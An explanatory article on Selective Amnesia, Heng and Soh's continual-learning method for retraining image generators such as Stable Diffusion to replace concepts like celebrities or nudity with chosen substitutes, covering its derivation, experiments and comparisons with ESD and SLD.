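# Selective Amnesia: Alvin Heng and Harold Soh's method for making generative models forget concepts

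## What Selective Amnesia is for, and the ideas it builds on

Selective Amnesia (SA) is a method for retraining an image-generating model to produce a chosen substitute in place of a chosen concept. A concept is anything a class label or text prompt can specify, such as a digit, an object, a person, an art style or nudity. After one such retraining, the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion responds to prompts containing "Brad Pitt" with pictures of an ordinary middle-aged man. The rest of the prompt still has its effect, so "Brad Pitt in a grocery store" produces an unidentifiable man in a grocery store.

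Alvin Heng and Harold Soh, of the National University of Singapore, described the method in *Selective Amnesia*, which they posted on the preprint server arXiv in May 2023. A version focused on celebrity deepfakes, *Continual Learning for Forgetting in Deep Generative Models*, appeared at a workshop at the machine learning conference ICML that summer. The full paper appeared at NeurIPS 2023 as a "spotlight", a distinction given to a small share of accepted papers.

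SA is meant to make generative models safer. Text-to-image models can produce realistic pictures of things that never happened, and Heng and Soh give deepfakes and nude images of celebrities as examples of misuse. SA starts from a finished model and does not need the original training data, because the model can generate the images for retraining. Heng and Soh object to the simplest alternative, leaving the offending material out of the training data, because filtering billions of images is hard and each new concept to be forgotten would require training the model again from scratch. Their conference slides describe the aim for one application as "Generate clothed persons when prompted for nudity".

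Misuse of this kind has become much more common since 2023. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, estimated for The New York Times that the chatbot Grok posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women on X in nine days around New Year. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, put the total above three million, including some 23,000 images of children, though it counted swimwear as sexual and extrapolated the figure for children from 101 images in a sample of 20,000. UNICEF USA, citing a survey in 11 countries, reports that at least 1.2 million children had their pictures turned into sexually explicit deepfakes within a year. Some countries punish the person who makes the image. In South Korea the maximum sentence is seven years in prison, according to Bailie (2026), in *Criminal Justice (Sentencing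 etc) Bill*, a briefing for the Northern Ireland Assembly. The US Take It Down Act gives platforms 48 hours to remove an intimate image after a report, and the Federal Trade Commission collects complaints about platforms that miss the deadline, according to the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). Since 2 December 2026, the European Union has barred providers from placing an AI system on its market without adequate technical safeguards against creating such material, according to Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*.

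SA would address only part of this problem. The Grok scandal was about users altering real photographs, whereas Heng and Soh tested SA on class labels and text prompts. They also warn that someone could use the method to alter concepts maliciously, "such as erasing historical events". The procedure doesn't require the concept to be harmful, so the steps that replace Brad Pitt with an anonymous man would work equally well to replace a massacre with a quiet street. Heng and Soh ask the research community to take care that such tools improve generative models and do no further harm, but they propose no technical barrier to misuse.

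Heng studied physics, earning a bachelor's degree at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore and a master's at the University of Toronto, before beginning doctoral research with Soh in August 2021, according to his CV (Heng, 2023). His later papers on reliability concern models that are too confident when they make mistakes. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model*, Heng, Thiery and Soh (2024) warn that neural networks are overconfident when they misjudge unfamiliar inputs, which could cause trouble in robotics, healthcare, finance and criminal justice. They use a single image-generating model to detect such inputs. In *Know When to Abstain*, Heng and Soh (2025) work out when a classifier should decline to answer. They observe that predictive models typically return a prediction for every input, however uncertain, whereas a person can say "I don't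 know", and they would like models to pass doubtful cases to human experts.

### The models that SA retrains

SA applies to conditional generative models, which learn from pairs of an image $x$ and a concept $c$. The model's weights $\theta$ define a probability distribution $p(x \mid \theta, c)$ over all possible images given the concept, and the model generates an image by sampling from this distribution. The concept $c$ can be as simple as a label from 0 to 9, in a model of handwritten digits, or as open-ended as a sentence.

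The value of $p(x \mid \theta, c)$ for a particular image is that image's likelihood. Training searches for the weights that make the logarithm of this number as high as possible, on average, over the training data:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{p(x,c)} \log p(x \mid \theta, c)$$

Forgetting Brad Pitt, for example, means that the model should assign photographs of him a low likelihood under the prompt "Brad Pitt", while leaving the likelihood of all other images under their own prompts unchanged.

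Likelihood can be misleading, however. Heng and colleagues trained a model on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. The model then assigned higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers, which it had never seen, than to those photographs. As a test for telling the two sets apart, likelihood scored 0.091 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guesswork, meaning it was wrong almost every time. So it makes sense that Heng and Soh also judged SA by the pictures the model generated, using separate classifiers to look for the forgotten concept.

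The simplest model in their experiments is a conditional variational autoencoder (VAE), which consists of two networks. An encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers $z$, the latent variables, and a decoder turns $z$ and the label $c$ back into an image. To generate something new, one draws $z$ at random and runs the decoder alone. The exact likelihood of an image would require adding up the contributions of every $z$ that might have produced it, and for a neural network that sum is out of reach. Training relies instead on the evidence lower bound (ELBO), a computable quantity that never exceeds the log-likelihood:

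$$\log p(x \mid \theta, c) \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid \phi, x, c)}\big[\log p(x \mid \theta, z, c)\big] - D_{KL}\big(q(z \mid \phi, x, c)\,\|\,p(z \mid \theta, c)\big)$$

Here $q$ is the estimate, made by an encoder with weights $\phi$, of which $z$ produced the image $x$. The first term on the right measures how well the decoder rebuilds the image. The second is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It penalises estimates that differ from the distribution of $z$ used in generation.

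The ELBO is a lower bound, so it guarantees only a minimum value for the log-likelihood. Suppose an image has a log-likelihood of −90 and an ELBO of −100. If training raises the ELBO to −80, the log-likelihood must rise to at least −80. If training lowers the ELBO to −150, the log-likelihood can stay at −90 while the bound becomes looser. This isn't a problem in ordinary training, which is meant only to raise likelihoods. But a method for forgetting has to lower some of them, and lowering the ELBO doesn't reliably do that.

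Diffusion models, the family to which Stable Diffusion belongs, train on a version of the same bound but build their images differently. During training, a clean image $x_0$ is mixed with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\, \epsilon$$

The constant $\bar\alpha_t$ shrinks as the step number $t$ goes from 1 to $T$, so the last version of the image is almost pure noise. The network receives $x_t$, $t$ and $c$, and learns to predict the noise. Its squared error, summed over all the steps, equals the ELBO apart from the sign, a constant and the weighting of the steps, so smaller errors mean a higher bound. Generation runs the process backwards, starting with pure noise and removing a little of the predicted noise at each step until a clean image remains.

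Stable Diffusion carries out these steps on a compressed version of the image, which a decoder then expands to full size. Heng and Soh retrain only the diffusion network, not the encoder or decoder. A separate model, CLIP, converts the prompt into lists of numbers, one list per word or word fragment, which enter the diffusion network through its cross-attention layers. Each of these layers compares every region of the unfinished image with every piece of the prompt, then adds information from the text to each region, weighted by how strongly the two match. The prompt influences the image only through these layers, so anyone who wants to erase a concept can retrain them alone, which changes how the network responds to particular words, or retrain the other layers, which changes what it tends to draw under any prompt.

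Classifier-free guidance also strengthens the influence of the prompt. The network predicts the noise twice at every step, with the prompt and without it, and the sampling procedure exaggerates the difference between the two predictions. Two earlier methods of concept erasure used guidance to suppress unwanted content. Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), from Patrick Schramowski and colleagues, steers away from a concept during generation but leaves the weights unchanged, so a user who runs the model on their own computer can switch it off. Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), from Rohit Gandikota and colleagues, fine-tunes the weights so that the model steers away by itself. Both methods depend on guidance, and neither was built to let the user choose what replaces the erased concept. Heng and Soh wanted to offer that choice, with a method that would work on VAEs as well as diffusion models. Older research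 on making models forget data, which privacy rules such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation had encouraged, offered little help because most of it dealt with classifiers or required control over the original training.

An erasure method also needs a test of collateral damage. For the concepts that should survive, the usual measure is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). A standard image-recognition network converts a set of real images and a set of generated ones into lists of features, and the FID compares the means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$ of the two sets:

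$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_r - \mu_g\|^2 + \text{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

The subscripts stand for real and generated. A lower FID is better, and identical statistics give zero. Heng and Soh's CIFAR10 model scored 9.67 before any forgetting. The FID compares whole sets of images, so it can detect a general loss of quality or variety, but a low score does not rule out damage to a few individual concepts.

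### Turning continual learning around

A neural network keeps everything it has learned in a single set of weights. If it learns task A and then trains only on task B, the updates for B overwrite weights on which A depended, and its performance on A can collapse. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Continual learning is the field that tries to prevent it, so that a network which knows A comes to know A and B:

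$$\theta_A \rightarrow \theta_{A,B}$$

Heng and Soh's central idea is to run the arrow the other way. Their starting point is a model that already generates both A and B, and the goal is a model that generates only B:

$$\theta_{A,B} \rightarrow \theta_B$$

In Heng and Soh's digit experiment, A is the digit 0 and B is the digits 1 to 9. More generally, they divide the data into a forget set and a remember set that share no labels.

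Selective Amnesia borrows from a field devoted to preventing forgetting, an irony the paper itself notes. The field's methods are useful here because the main difficulty is preserving everything else the model has learned. Further training easily damages old abilities, so it is not hard to make a network forget the digit 0, but it is hard to do so without making it forget the other nine digits too. In Stable Diffusion, the remember set is nearly everything that a caption can describe, and no one can check it item by item.

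The notation $\theta_B$ also suggests a model that never learned A, but SA takes a model that has learned A and trains it to produce something else when asked for A. The two models may behave alike under ordinary prompts but still differ in what a determined user can get them to produce.

SA carries out the reversal with two existing tools from continual learning. Elastic Weight Consolidation (EWC) penalizes changes to the weights that matter most to what the network has already learned, and generative replay trains the model on images it generated earlier. Heng and Soh add a surrogate distribution, the substitute images that the model learns to produce when a prompt names the forgotten concept.

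## How the training objective makes a model forget one thing and keep the rest

Heng and Soh derive SA from Bayes' rule. Ordinary training looks for the weights that make the data most likely, while a Bayesian approach considers the posterior $p(\theta \mid D)$, the probability of the weights $\theta$ given the data $D$. The data consist of the forget set $D_f$ and the remember set $D_r$. The original weights $\theta^*$ are the most probable ones given both sets, and SA looks for weights that are probable given $D_r$ alone.

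A model that learns from $D_r$ and then from $D_f$ ends up with this log-posterior:

$$\log p(\theta \mid D_f, D_r) = \log p(D_f \mid \theta) + \log p(\theta \mid D_r) + C$$

The constant $C$ collects everything that doesn't depend on the weights. Rearranging gives the quantity that SA needs:

$$\log p(\theta \mid D_r) = -\log p(D_f \mid \theta) + \log p(\theta \mid D_f, D_r) + C$$

Training increases the left side by lowering the likelihood of the forget set while keeping the weights probable given the full dataset. If both terms on the right were exact, the forget set's influence would cancel out, leaving the posterior of a model that had never seen it. But nobody can compute the full posterior of a large neural network, so the method uses an approximation, which makes the cancellation inexact.

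### Protecting the weights that matter

The approximation is Elastic Weight Consolidation, which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, introduced so that one network could learn several tasks in a row. They treat the posterior as a bell curve centred on the trained weights, with each weight independent of the others. The logarithm of a bell curve is a parabola, so the log-posterior turns into a quadratic penalty, $\Omega(\theta)$, on moving away from $\theta^*$:

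$$\log p(\theta \mid D_f, D_r) \approx -\lambda\,\Omega(\theta) + C, \qquad \Omega(\theta) = \sum_i \frac{F_i}{2}(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the overall strength of the penalty, and the Fisher information $F_i$ sets its strength for weight $i$. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to springs that tie each weight to its old value, with stiffer springs for the weights that matter more.

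Fisher information measures how sensitive the model's output is to a weight. To compute it, one takes images from the model, works out how steeply the log-likelihood of each image changes with the weight, squares these slopes and averages them. VAEs and diffusion models can't supply the log-likelihood itself, so Heng and Soh use the ELBO:

$$F_i = \mathbb{E}_{p(x \mid \theta^*, c)\,p(c)}\left[\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial \theta_i} \text{ELBO}(x \mid \theta, c)\right)^2\right]$$

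Suppose that $\lambda = 10$ and that training moves two weights by 0.5 each. The first is sensitive, with $F = 4$, so its penalty is $10 \times \frac{4}{2} \times 0.25 = 5$. The second is insensitive, with $F = 0.01$, so its penalty is 0.0125. The second weight would have to move by 10, twenty times as far as the first, to incur the same penalty. Training therefore mostly changes weights that the model's existing abilities hardly depend on.

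Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) must resist changes more strongly in the weights that matter most to earlier tasks. Kirkpatrick and colleagues showed this by training a network on a series of digit-recognition tasks, each with the pixels shuffled differently. Ordinary training ruined performance on the earlier tasks. Penalizing changes to every weight equally protected those tasks much better, but the network could not learn the next one properly. With EWC, it learned the new tasks and still performed well on the old ones.

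The right scale for $\lambda$ depends on how one computes $F$. In *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, van de Ven (2025) compared several common methods. One popular shortcut squares the combined slope of a whole batch of images instead of squaring each image's slope separately, and it needed a $\lambda$ orders of magnitude larger than the exact calculation did. On a harder test with CIFAR10 photographs, the exact calculation reached 84.9% accuracy, compared with 83.4% for the shortcut and 69.5% without EWC. Van de Ven advises researchers not to copy the best $\lambda$ from another paper, and the same caution applies to the values that Heng and Soh report.

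### Replaying what the model should keep

The objective so far uses no images from the remember set. In preliminary experiments, Heng and Soh found that the model gradually lost its ability to generate the remembered concepts, even with the EWC penalty. The penalty offers only rough protection because the bell curve describes the posterior well only near $\theta^*$ and ignores interactions between weights.

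Heng and Soh therefore added generative replay. Shin, Lee and colleagues developed this method in *Continual Learning with Deep Generative Replay* (2017) for classifiers that can't store their old training data. A generative model imitates the old data, and the classifier trains on a mixture of imitations and new data. In one test, they trained five digit classifiers in sequence. Each one after the first learned only from images and answers generated by its predecessor. Accuracy was 98.81% for the first classifier and 98.56% for the fifth. Replaying random noise instead of realistic images did nothing to prevent forgetting. SA doesn't use a separate generator.

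To fit replay into the derivation, Heng and Soh add the log-likelihood of the remember set, $\log p(D_r \mid \theta)$, to both sides of the equation. By Bayes' rule, the left side becomes $2\log p(\theta \mid D_r) - \log p(\theta)$, plus a constant. Dividing by two gives

$$\log p(\theta \mid D_r) = \frac{1}{2}\Big[\log p(x_r \mid \theta, c_r) - \log p(x_f \mid \theta, c_f) - \lambda\,\Omega(\theta) + \log p(\theta)\Big] + C$$

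where the subscripts $f$ and $r$ mark images and labels from the two sets. The last term in the bracket is the prior, which describes how plausible the weights were before any data. Heng and Soh treat all weights as equally plausible beforehand, so this term is constant and drops out. The factor of one half doesn't affect which weights are best.

### Why pushing the likelihood down fails

Maximising this expression would still mean lowering the likelihood of the forget set, and only the ELBO is available for that. The two differ by an exact amount, which *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) derives. With a label added, it is

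$$\log p(x \mid \theta, c) - \text{ELBO}(x \mid \theta, c) = D_{KL}\big(q(z \mid \phi, x, c)\,\|\,p(z \mid \theta, x, c)\big)$$

The right side measures the encoder's error in inferring which latent variables produced the image. Training can therefore lower the ELBO just by making the encoder worse. A VAE doesn't use its encoder to generate images, so the decoder could still generate the digit it was meant to forget as well as before.

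Heng and Soh tried this direct approach, with both the EWC penalty and the replay term, on a VAE trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The digit to forget was 0. The model still generated zeros, and its other digits became much worse.

Minimizing even an exact likelihood would cause trouble, because its logarithm has no lower limit. Once the model has stopped producing the concept, training can still improve the objective by making the old images ever less likely, even as the model gets worse at everything else. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) describes this problem in language models, which produced gibberish after such training even when the objective included a term for the text they should keep. In *Ascent Fails to Forget* (2025), training CIFAR10 models to perform worse on selected images usually either broke them or left them little changed.

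Lowering the bound directly can work, though. *Unlearning in Diffusion models under Data Constraints* (Panda, M S and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same rearrangement of Bayes' rule and lowers the bound while penalising changes to the weights. It reports removing classes from diffusion models trained on three datasets, including MNIST and CIFAR10. A diffusion model adds noise by a fixed recipe and has no learned encoder to damage, which may make the approach safer there than in a VAE, though there is still no guarantee.

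### Raising the likelihood of substitutes

Heng and Soh's solution is to raise the likelihood of something else. For any given label, the model has a fixed total of probability to share among all possible images. If training moves most of it to substitutes, little remains for the originals. The substitutes come from a surrogate distribution $q(x \mid c_f)$, which the user chooses. (This $q$ describes images and has nothing to do with the encoder's $q$.) The objective to maximise is now

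$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{q(x \mid c)\,p_f(c)}\big[\log p(x \mid \theta, c)\big] - \lambda\,\Omega(\theta) + \mathbb{E}_{p(x \mid c)\,p_r(c)}\big[\log p(x \mid \theta, c)\big]$$

where $p_f(c)$ and $p_r(c)$ are the distributions of labels to forget and to remember. The first term trains the model to answer the forgotten label with substitutes, the second protects important weights, and the third replays the remembered concepts. Both likelihoods now have to go up, so training can safely replace them with their ELBOs.

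For a diffusion model, a higher ELBO means a smaller error in predicting the noise. Heng and Soh's paper writes the diffusion ELBO as the squared error without a minus sign, and anyone who maximised that expression would train the network to predict noise badly. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, derive the error as a bound on the negative log-likelihood, which training minimises. In that form, SA for diffusion models minimises

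$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{substitutes}}\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c_f)\|^2 + \mathbb{E}_{\text{replay}}\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c_r)\|^2 + \lambda\,\Omega(\theta)$$

where $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's prediction of the noise $\epsilon$. The usual squared error also gives the steps different weights from those in the true bound, so its link to likelihood is looser. Ho and colleagues found that the simpler weighting produced much better pictures, with an FID of 3.17 against 13.51, although the true bound gave slightly better likelihoods.

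The change to substitutes also gives SA's final objective the form of ordinary continual learning with EWC and replay, except that the new task, producing substitutes for the forgotten label, contradicts an old one. The remaining step is to show that learning the new task lowers the likelihood of the original images.

### What the theorem guarantees

Heng and Soh's Theorem 1 compares two sets of weights. The original weights $\theta^*$ must reproduce the full data distribution exactly. The weights $\theta^q$ are the best possible ones for the surrogate term alone, so they maximise $\mathbb{E}_{q(x \mid c)\,p_f(c)}[\log p(x \mid \theta, c)]$. If the surrogate differs from the original distribution, then

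$$\mathbb{E}_{p(x \mid c)\,p_f(c)}\big[\log p(x \mid \theta^q, c)\big] \leq \mathbb{E}_{p(x \mid c)\,p_f(c)}\big[\log p(x \mid \theta^*, c)\big]$$

In other words, the images to be forgotten are on average no more likely under the new weights than under the old ones.

The proof subtracts the right side from the left, then adds and subtracts $\log p(x \mid c)$, the logarithm of the true distribution. For each forgotten label this leaves a difference between two divergences:

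$$D_{KL}\big(p(x \mid c)\,\|\,p(x \mid \theta^*, c)\big) - D_{KL}\big(p(x \mid c)\,\|\,p(x \mid \theta^q, c)\big)$$

The first is zero because the original model is perfect. The second can't be negative, so the difference is zero or less.

By Corollary 1, if $\theta^q$ reproduces the surrogate distribution exactly, the average log-likelihood of the original images falls by $D_{KL}(p(x \mid c_f)\,\|\,q(x \mid c_f))$, averaged over the forgotten labels if there are several. The more the surrogate images differ from the originals, the larger the fall.

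Imagine a model that can produce only four types of image: airplanes, birds, ships and trucks. Asked for an airplane, it produces them with probabilities $p = (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1)$. If the surrogate is uniform, with a probability of 0.25 for each type, the log-likelihood falls by

$$0.7 \ln\frac{0.7}{0.25} + 3 \times 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.25} \approx 0.45$$

The unit is the nat, which goes with natural logarithms. If the surrogate instead consists mainly of birds, with $q = (0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1)$, the fall is

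$$0.7 \ln\frac{0.7}{0.1} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.7} \approx 1.17$$

The ship and truck terms are zero because their probabilities don't change. The uniform surrogate still produces an airplane 25% of the time, compared with only 10% for the bird surrogate.

Heng and Soh suggest random pixels as a simple surrogate because noise is very different from natural images. The example shows that a specific surrogate can be further from the original than a uniform one, so the corollary is no reason to prefer noise to a realistic surrogate, such as those they chose for Stable Diffusion.

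Of the theorem's three main limits, the least important is its assumption that the original model fits its data perfectly, which no real model does. The proof shows that even without this assumption, the likelihood still falls whenever $\theta^q$ fits the original images worse than $\theta^*$ did, and a clearly different surrogate should ensure that.

A more serious limit is that the theorem applies only to the optimum of the surrogate term. Real training also includes the EWC penalty, which pulls the weights back towards $\theta^*$, and it stops after a set number of steps, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover the resulting weights.

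The theorem also covers only the labels being forgotten. If SA replaces the images for "Brad Pitt", the inequality applies to that prompt but not to a description of him that omits his name. This hardly matters for a model with ten fixed class labels, but a text-to-image model accepts many descriptions of the same thing. The theorem doesn't rule out that someone could later recover the concept from the weights, either.

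### The procedure

In practice, SA takes four steps:

1. **Generate samples.** Use the original model to produce images of the concepts to keep, and save a copy of its weights. For the MNIST model, Heng and Soh generated 50,000 samples for the Fisher calculation and drew replay images from a frozen copy during training. Diffusion models are slower, so there they stored 5,000 images and used them for both purposes.
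2. **Compute the Fisher information.** For each sample, find the slope of the ELBO with respect to every weight, square it, and average over the samples.
3. **Choose the substitutes.** In the class-forgetting tests, these were images with every pixel value drawn at random.
4. **Train.** Show the model substitutes with the forgotten label and replay images with their own labels, and update the weights to improve the three-term objective.

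None of these steps needs the original training data. The last step took 10,000 training iterations for MNIST, compared with 100,000 to train the original model, and 20,000 for CIFAR10, compared with 800,000.

### Tests on digits and airplanes

Heng and Soh tested the method on the digit 0 in MNIST and on the "airplane" class in two sets of photographs, CIFAR10 and STL10. They generated 500 images of the forgotten class with each retrained model and ran them through a separate classifier. If the images contained no information about the class, an ideal classifier would give each of the ten classes a probability of 0.1. The entropy of its prediction, a measure of uncertainty, would then be 2.30, the maximum possible.

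| | MNIST "0" | CIFAR10 "airplane" | STL10 "airplane" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of penalty, $\lambda$ | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Probability of forgotten class | 0.967 → 0.058 | 0.979 → 0.156 | 0.987 → 0.019 |
| Classifier entropy | 0.10 → 2.19 | 0.03 → 1.47 | 0.04 → 1.80 |
| FID of the other classes | not reported | 9.67 → 9.08 | 14.5 → 18.0 |
| Precision of the other classes | not reported | 0.390 → 0.412 | 0.356 → 0.378 |
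| Recall of the other classes | not reported | 0.788 → 0.767 | 0.796 → 0.713 |

All three models stopped producing recognisable examples of the forgotten class and generated noise instead. The STL10 probability of 0.019 is well below the 0.1 expected from random guessing, so the classifier was assigning the noise to other classes. It had been trained only on photographs and had no "none of these" option, so the lower probability doesn't mean that forgetting went further on STL10 than on MNIST.

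The remaining classes held up well on CIFAR10 and less well on STL10. Surprisingly, the CIFAR10 model's FID improved, and was even better than the 9.46 of a model that Heng and Soh trained from scratch on the other nine classes, which should represent ideal forgetting. In both photographic tests, precision (the share of generated images that fall within the range of real ones) rose, while recall (the share of real images that fall within the range of generated ones) fell. The models therefore produced more convincing but less varied images. The gain outweighed the loss on CIFAR10 but not on STL10, which helps to explain the CIFAR10 model's better FID.

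Heng and Soh attribute the loss of variety to the small replay set, since 5,000 images can't represent everything the model could generate. They expect a larger set to help but did not test this. Classifier-free guidance, which they used to generate the images, may also have contributed because it tends to favour typical examples of a class.

They also removed or weakened parts of the objective on CIFAR10 to see which ones mattered:

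| CIFAR10 setting | FID | Precision | Recall | Probability of "airplane" | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\lambda = 1$ | 19.3 | 0.286 | 0.770 | 0.700 | 0.98 |
| $\lambda = 10$ | 9.08 | 0.412 | 0.767 | 0.156 | 1.47 |
| $\lambda = 50$ | 8.41 | 0.428 | 0.760 | 0.142 | 1.17 |
| $\lambda = 100$ | 8.33 | 0.429 | 0.758 | 0.235 | 1.07 |
| $\lambda = 10$, no replay | 126 | 0.030 | 0.268 | 0.737 | 0.89 |

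Replay matters most. Without it, the FID rose to 126 and the other classes visibly deteriorated, even with the EWC penalty in place. The penalty matters too, since weakening it to $\lambda = 1$ doubled the FID. As $\lambda$ increased from 10 to 100, precision improved slightly and recall fell slightly.

The probabilities of "airplane" are harder to interpret. A weaker penalty lets the model change more, so forgetting should be easier at $\lambda = 1$, yet the classifier still assigned "airplane" a probability of 0.700. The model may have forgotten less, or the classifier may have misclassified a certain kind of noise as airplanes. The falling entropy above $\lambda = 10$ is ambiguous for the same reason. Heng and Soh interpret it as some information leaking into the forgotten images, but the probability of "airplane" was lower at $\lambda = 50$ than at $\lambda = 10$. Each row also gives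 a single figure without error bars, so small differences between settings may be due to chance.

The need to tune $\lambda$ is a weakness SA shares with other methods. In *Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, Khalafi, Ribeiro and Ding (2026) criticise methods that combine forgetting and remembering terms using hand-picked weights, because the results are sensitive to those weights and values that work for one task may not suit another. They propose setting a minimum distance from the unwanted concept and letting the training procedure find the weights that achieve it with the least change to the model. The user still has to choose that distance, but it describes the desired result more directly than $\lambda$. SA's results partly support the criticism. Performance on CIFAR10 changed little for $\lambda$ between 10 and 100 but collapsed at 1, and Heng and Soh used different values for MNIST,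 the photographs and Stable Diffusion.

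## Choosing the replacement: celebrities and nudity in Stable Diffusion

Random noise is a poor substitute in a text-to-image model, because someone who types "Brad Pitt in a grocery store" might accept a picture of a different man but would have little use for noise. Heng and Soh therefore had Stable Diffusion generate realistic substitutes. To make it forget Brad Pitt, they trained it on images generated from the prompt "a middle aged man", and for Angelina Jolie they used "a middle aged woman". In a second version, they used "male clown" and "female clown" to test whether the replacement could be quite unrelated to the original.

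Heng and Soh used Stable Diffusion version 1.4 so that they could compare SA with SLD and ESD, which used the same version. They generated 5,000 random prompts with the language model GPT-3.5 and one image from each with Stable Diffusion, then used the images for both the Fisher information and replay. They used 1,000 substitute images for each celebrity. They trained on the three-term objective for 200 passes through these images, with $\lambda = 50$, and updated all the layers of the diffusion network.

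### How ESD and SLD suppress a concept

Classifier-free guidance normally strengthens a prompt's effect on the image. ESD and SLD both use it in reverse, steering the image away from a prompt that names the unwanted concept.

ESD builds the reversal into the weights. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, train the network so that its prediction for the concept $c$ matches this target:

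$$\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c) \leftarrow \epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, t) - \eta\,\big[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, t, c) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, t)\big]$$

A frozen copy of the original model, with weights $\theta^*$, supplies both predictions on the right, so the method needs only the concept's name, not outside images. The number $\eta$ sets how strongly ESD erases the concept. At $\eta = 1$, ESD removed 83% of nudity and lowered a classifier's accuracy on pictures of ordinary objects by 7%. At $\eta = 10$, it removed 92% and lowered the accuracy by 34%.

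SLD applies the reversal while the model is generating an image. Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, add a third noise prediction at each step, for a text that describes the unwanted content, and subtract a correction $\gamma$ from the usual guidance:

$$\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t) + s\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t) - \gamma\big]$$

Here $c$ is the user's prompt and $s$ is the guidance strength. The correction acts only on the parts of the prediction that move towards the unwanted content, and it can start a few steps late, once the composition has settled.

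Both formulas specify only what to move away from, so what appears instead depends on the rest of the prompt and on the model. When Schramowski and colleagues suppressed nudity, a medium setting tended to add a bikini and stronger settings something more like a dress, and a user could influence the replacement only by changing the strength. With SA, the user chooses the replacement by supplying pictures of it.

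### Brad Pitt and Angelina Jolie

To test the celebrity models, Heng and Soh had GPT-3.5 write 50 prompts containing each name and generated 20 images per prompt. They ran the 1,000 images for each celebrity through the Celebrity Detector, which GIPHY (2019) built to label its library of animated images. The detector finds faces and compares each with those of about 2,300 celebrities. On a validation set of almost 1,000 celebrities, GIPHY reported 98% precision at 75% coverage.

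The score in the table is the average probability that a face belongs to the forgotten celebrity, counting only images in which the detector found a face. SLD ran at its medium setting, and ESD retrained only the cross-attention layers.

| | Pitt: score | Pitt: images without a face | Jolie: score | Jolie: images without a face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.606 | 10.4% | 0.738 | 11.7% |
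| SLD | 0.005 | 14.1% | 0.033 | 11.9% |
| ESD | 0.020 | 34.7% | 0.034 | 32.6% |
| SA | 0.075 | 5.8% | 0.077 | 4.4% |

SA forgot the celebrities least but most often kept a person in the image. About a third of ESD's images had no face, and some of them were unrelated to the prompt. The score ignores faceless images, but SA still comes last if each one counts as a zero. The averages for Pitt would then be 0.071 for SA, 0.013 for ESD and 0.004 for SLD. For Jolie they would be 0.074 for SA, 0.023 for ESD and 0.029 for SLD, which puts ESD ahead of SLD. Heng and Soh noticed that SLD's faces were often distorted and suspect that this explains its low scores, but they did not test the idea.

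For Pitt, most of SA's faces scored close to zero but a few scored very high, so the standard deviation was 0.193, more than twice the mean. Heng and Soh looked at the five highest-scoring images and judged that nobody would mistake them for Pitt, with one possible exception. This suggests that most of those high scores were false alarms by the detector, but Heng and Soh knew which method had produced the images. They name human assessment as future work.

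Whether a missing face counts as a failure depends on the purpose. An empty street can't be a deepfake of Brad Pitt, but it is useless to someone who wanted a man in a grocery store. In *Six-CD*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue that an erasure method should preserve the harmless part of a prompt. If a model has forgotten Mickey Mouse, "Mickey Mouse is eating a burger" should still produce a picture of someone eating a burger. They measure this by comparing the image to the prompt with the unwanted name removed. Counting faces is a rougher test, since a plain portrait with no grocery store would pass. The *Six-CD* benchmark includes ESD and SLD but not SA.

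### Concept leakage

Making the model forget one celebrity can change its images of another. After SA replaced Angelina Jolie with a middle-aged woman, Heng and Soh prompted the model for Jennifer Aniston, Oprah Winfrey and Jackie Chan on stage. Aniston's face changed slightly, while Winfrey and Chan looked much the same. Heng and Soh call this "concept leakage" and suggest that the model associates Jolie more strongly with Aniston than with the other two because Jolie and Aniston are women of similar ethnicity. They show only a handful of sample images and report no scores for this effect.

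Larger experiments with other erasure methods showed the same pattern. In *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) erased concepts from Stable Diffusion and measured how well it could still generate 25 kinds of object, using 500 images of each. Erasing the English springer, a breed of dog, made images of other breeds much worse but left those of most vehicles, buildings and instruments intact. The exceptions were the oboe and the bell cote, a small shelter for church bells. The original model already generated both poorly, and almost any erasure made them worse.

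Heng and Soh could avoid the change to Aniston by retraining only the cross-attention layers, through which the words of the prompt enter. But leakage can also help the model replace Jolie when the prompt doesn't name her. The fully retrained model did this when they prompted it for a realistic portrayal from the film *Maleficent*, in which she plays the title role. Retraining only the cross-attention layers weakened this effect. They recommend retraining all layers to balance this wider forgetting against preserving other people's faces, and retraining only cross-attention if those faces must stay intact. They leave a precise measurement of the trade-off to future work.

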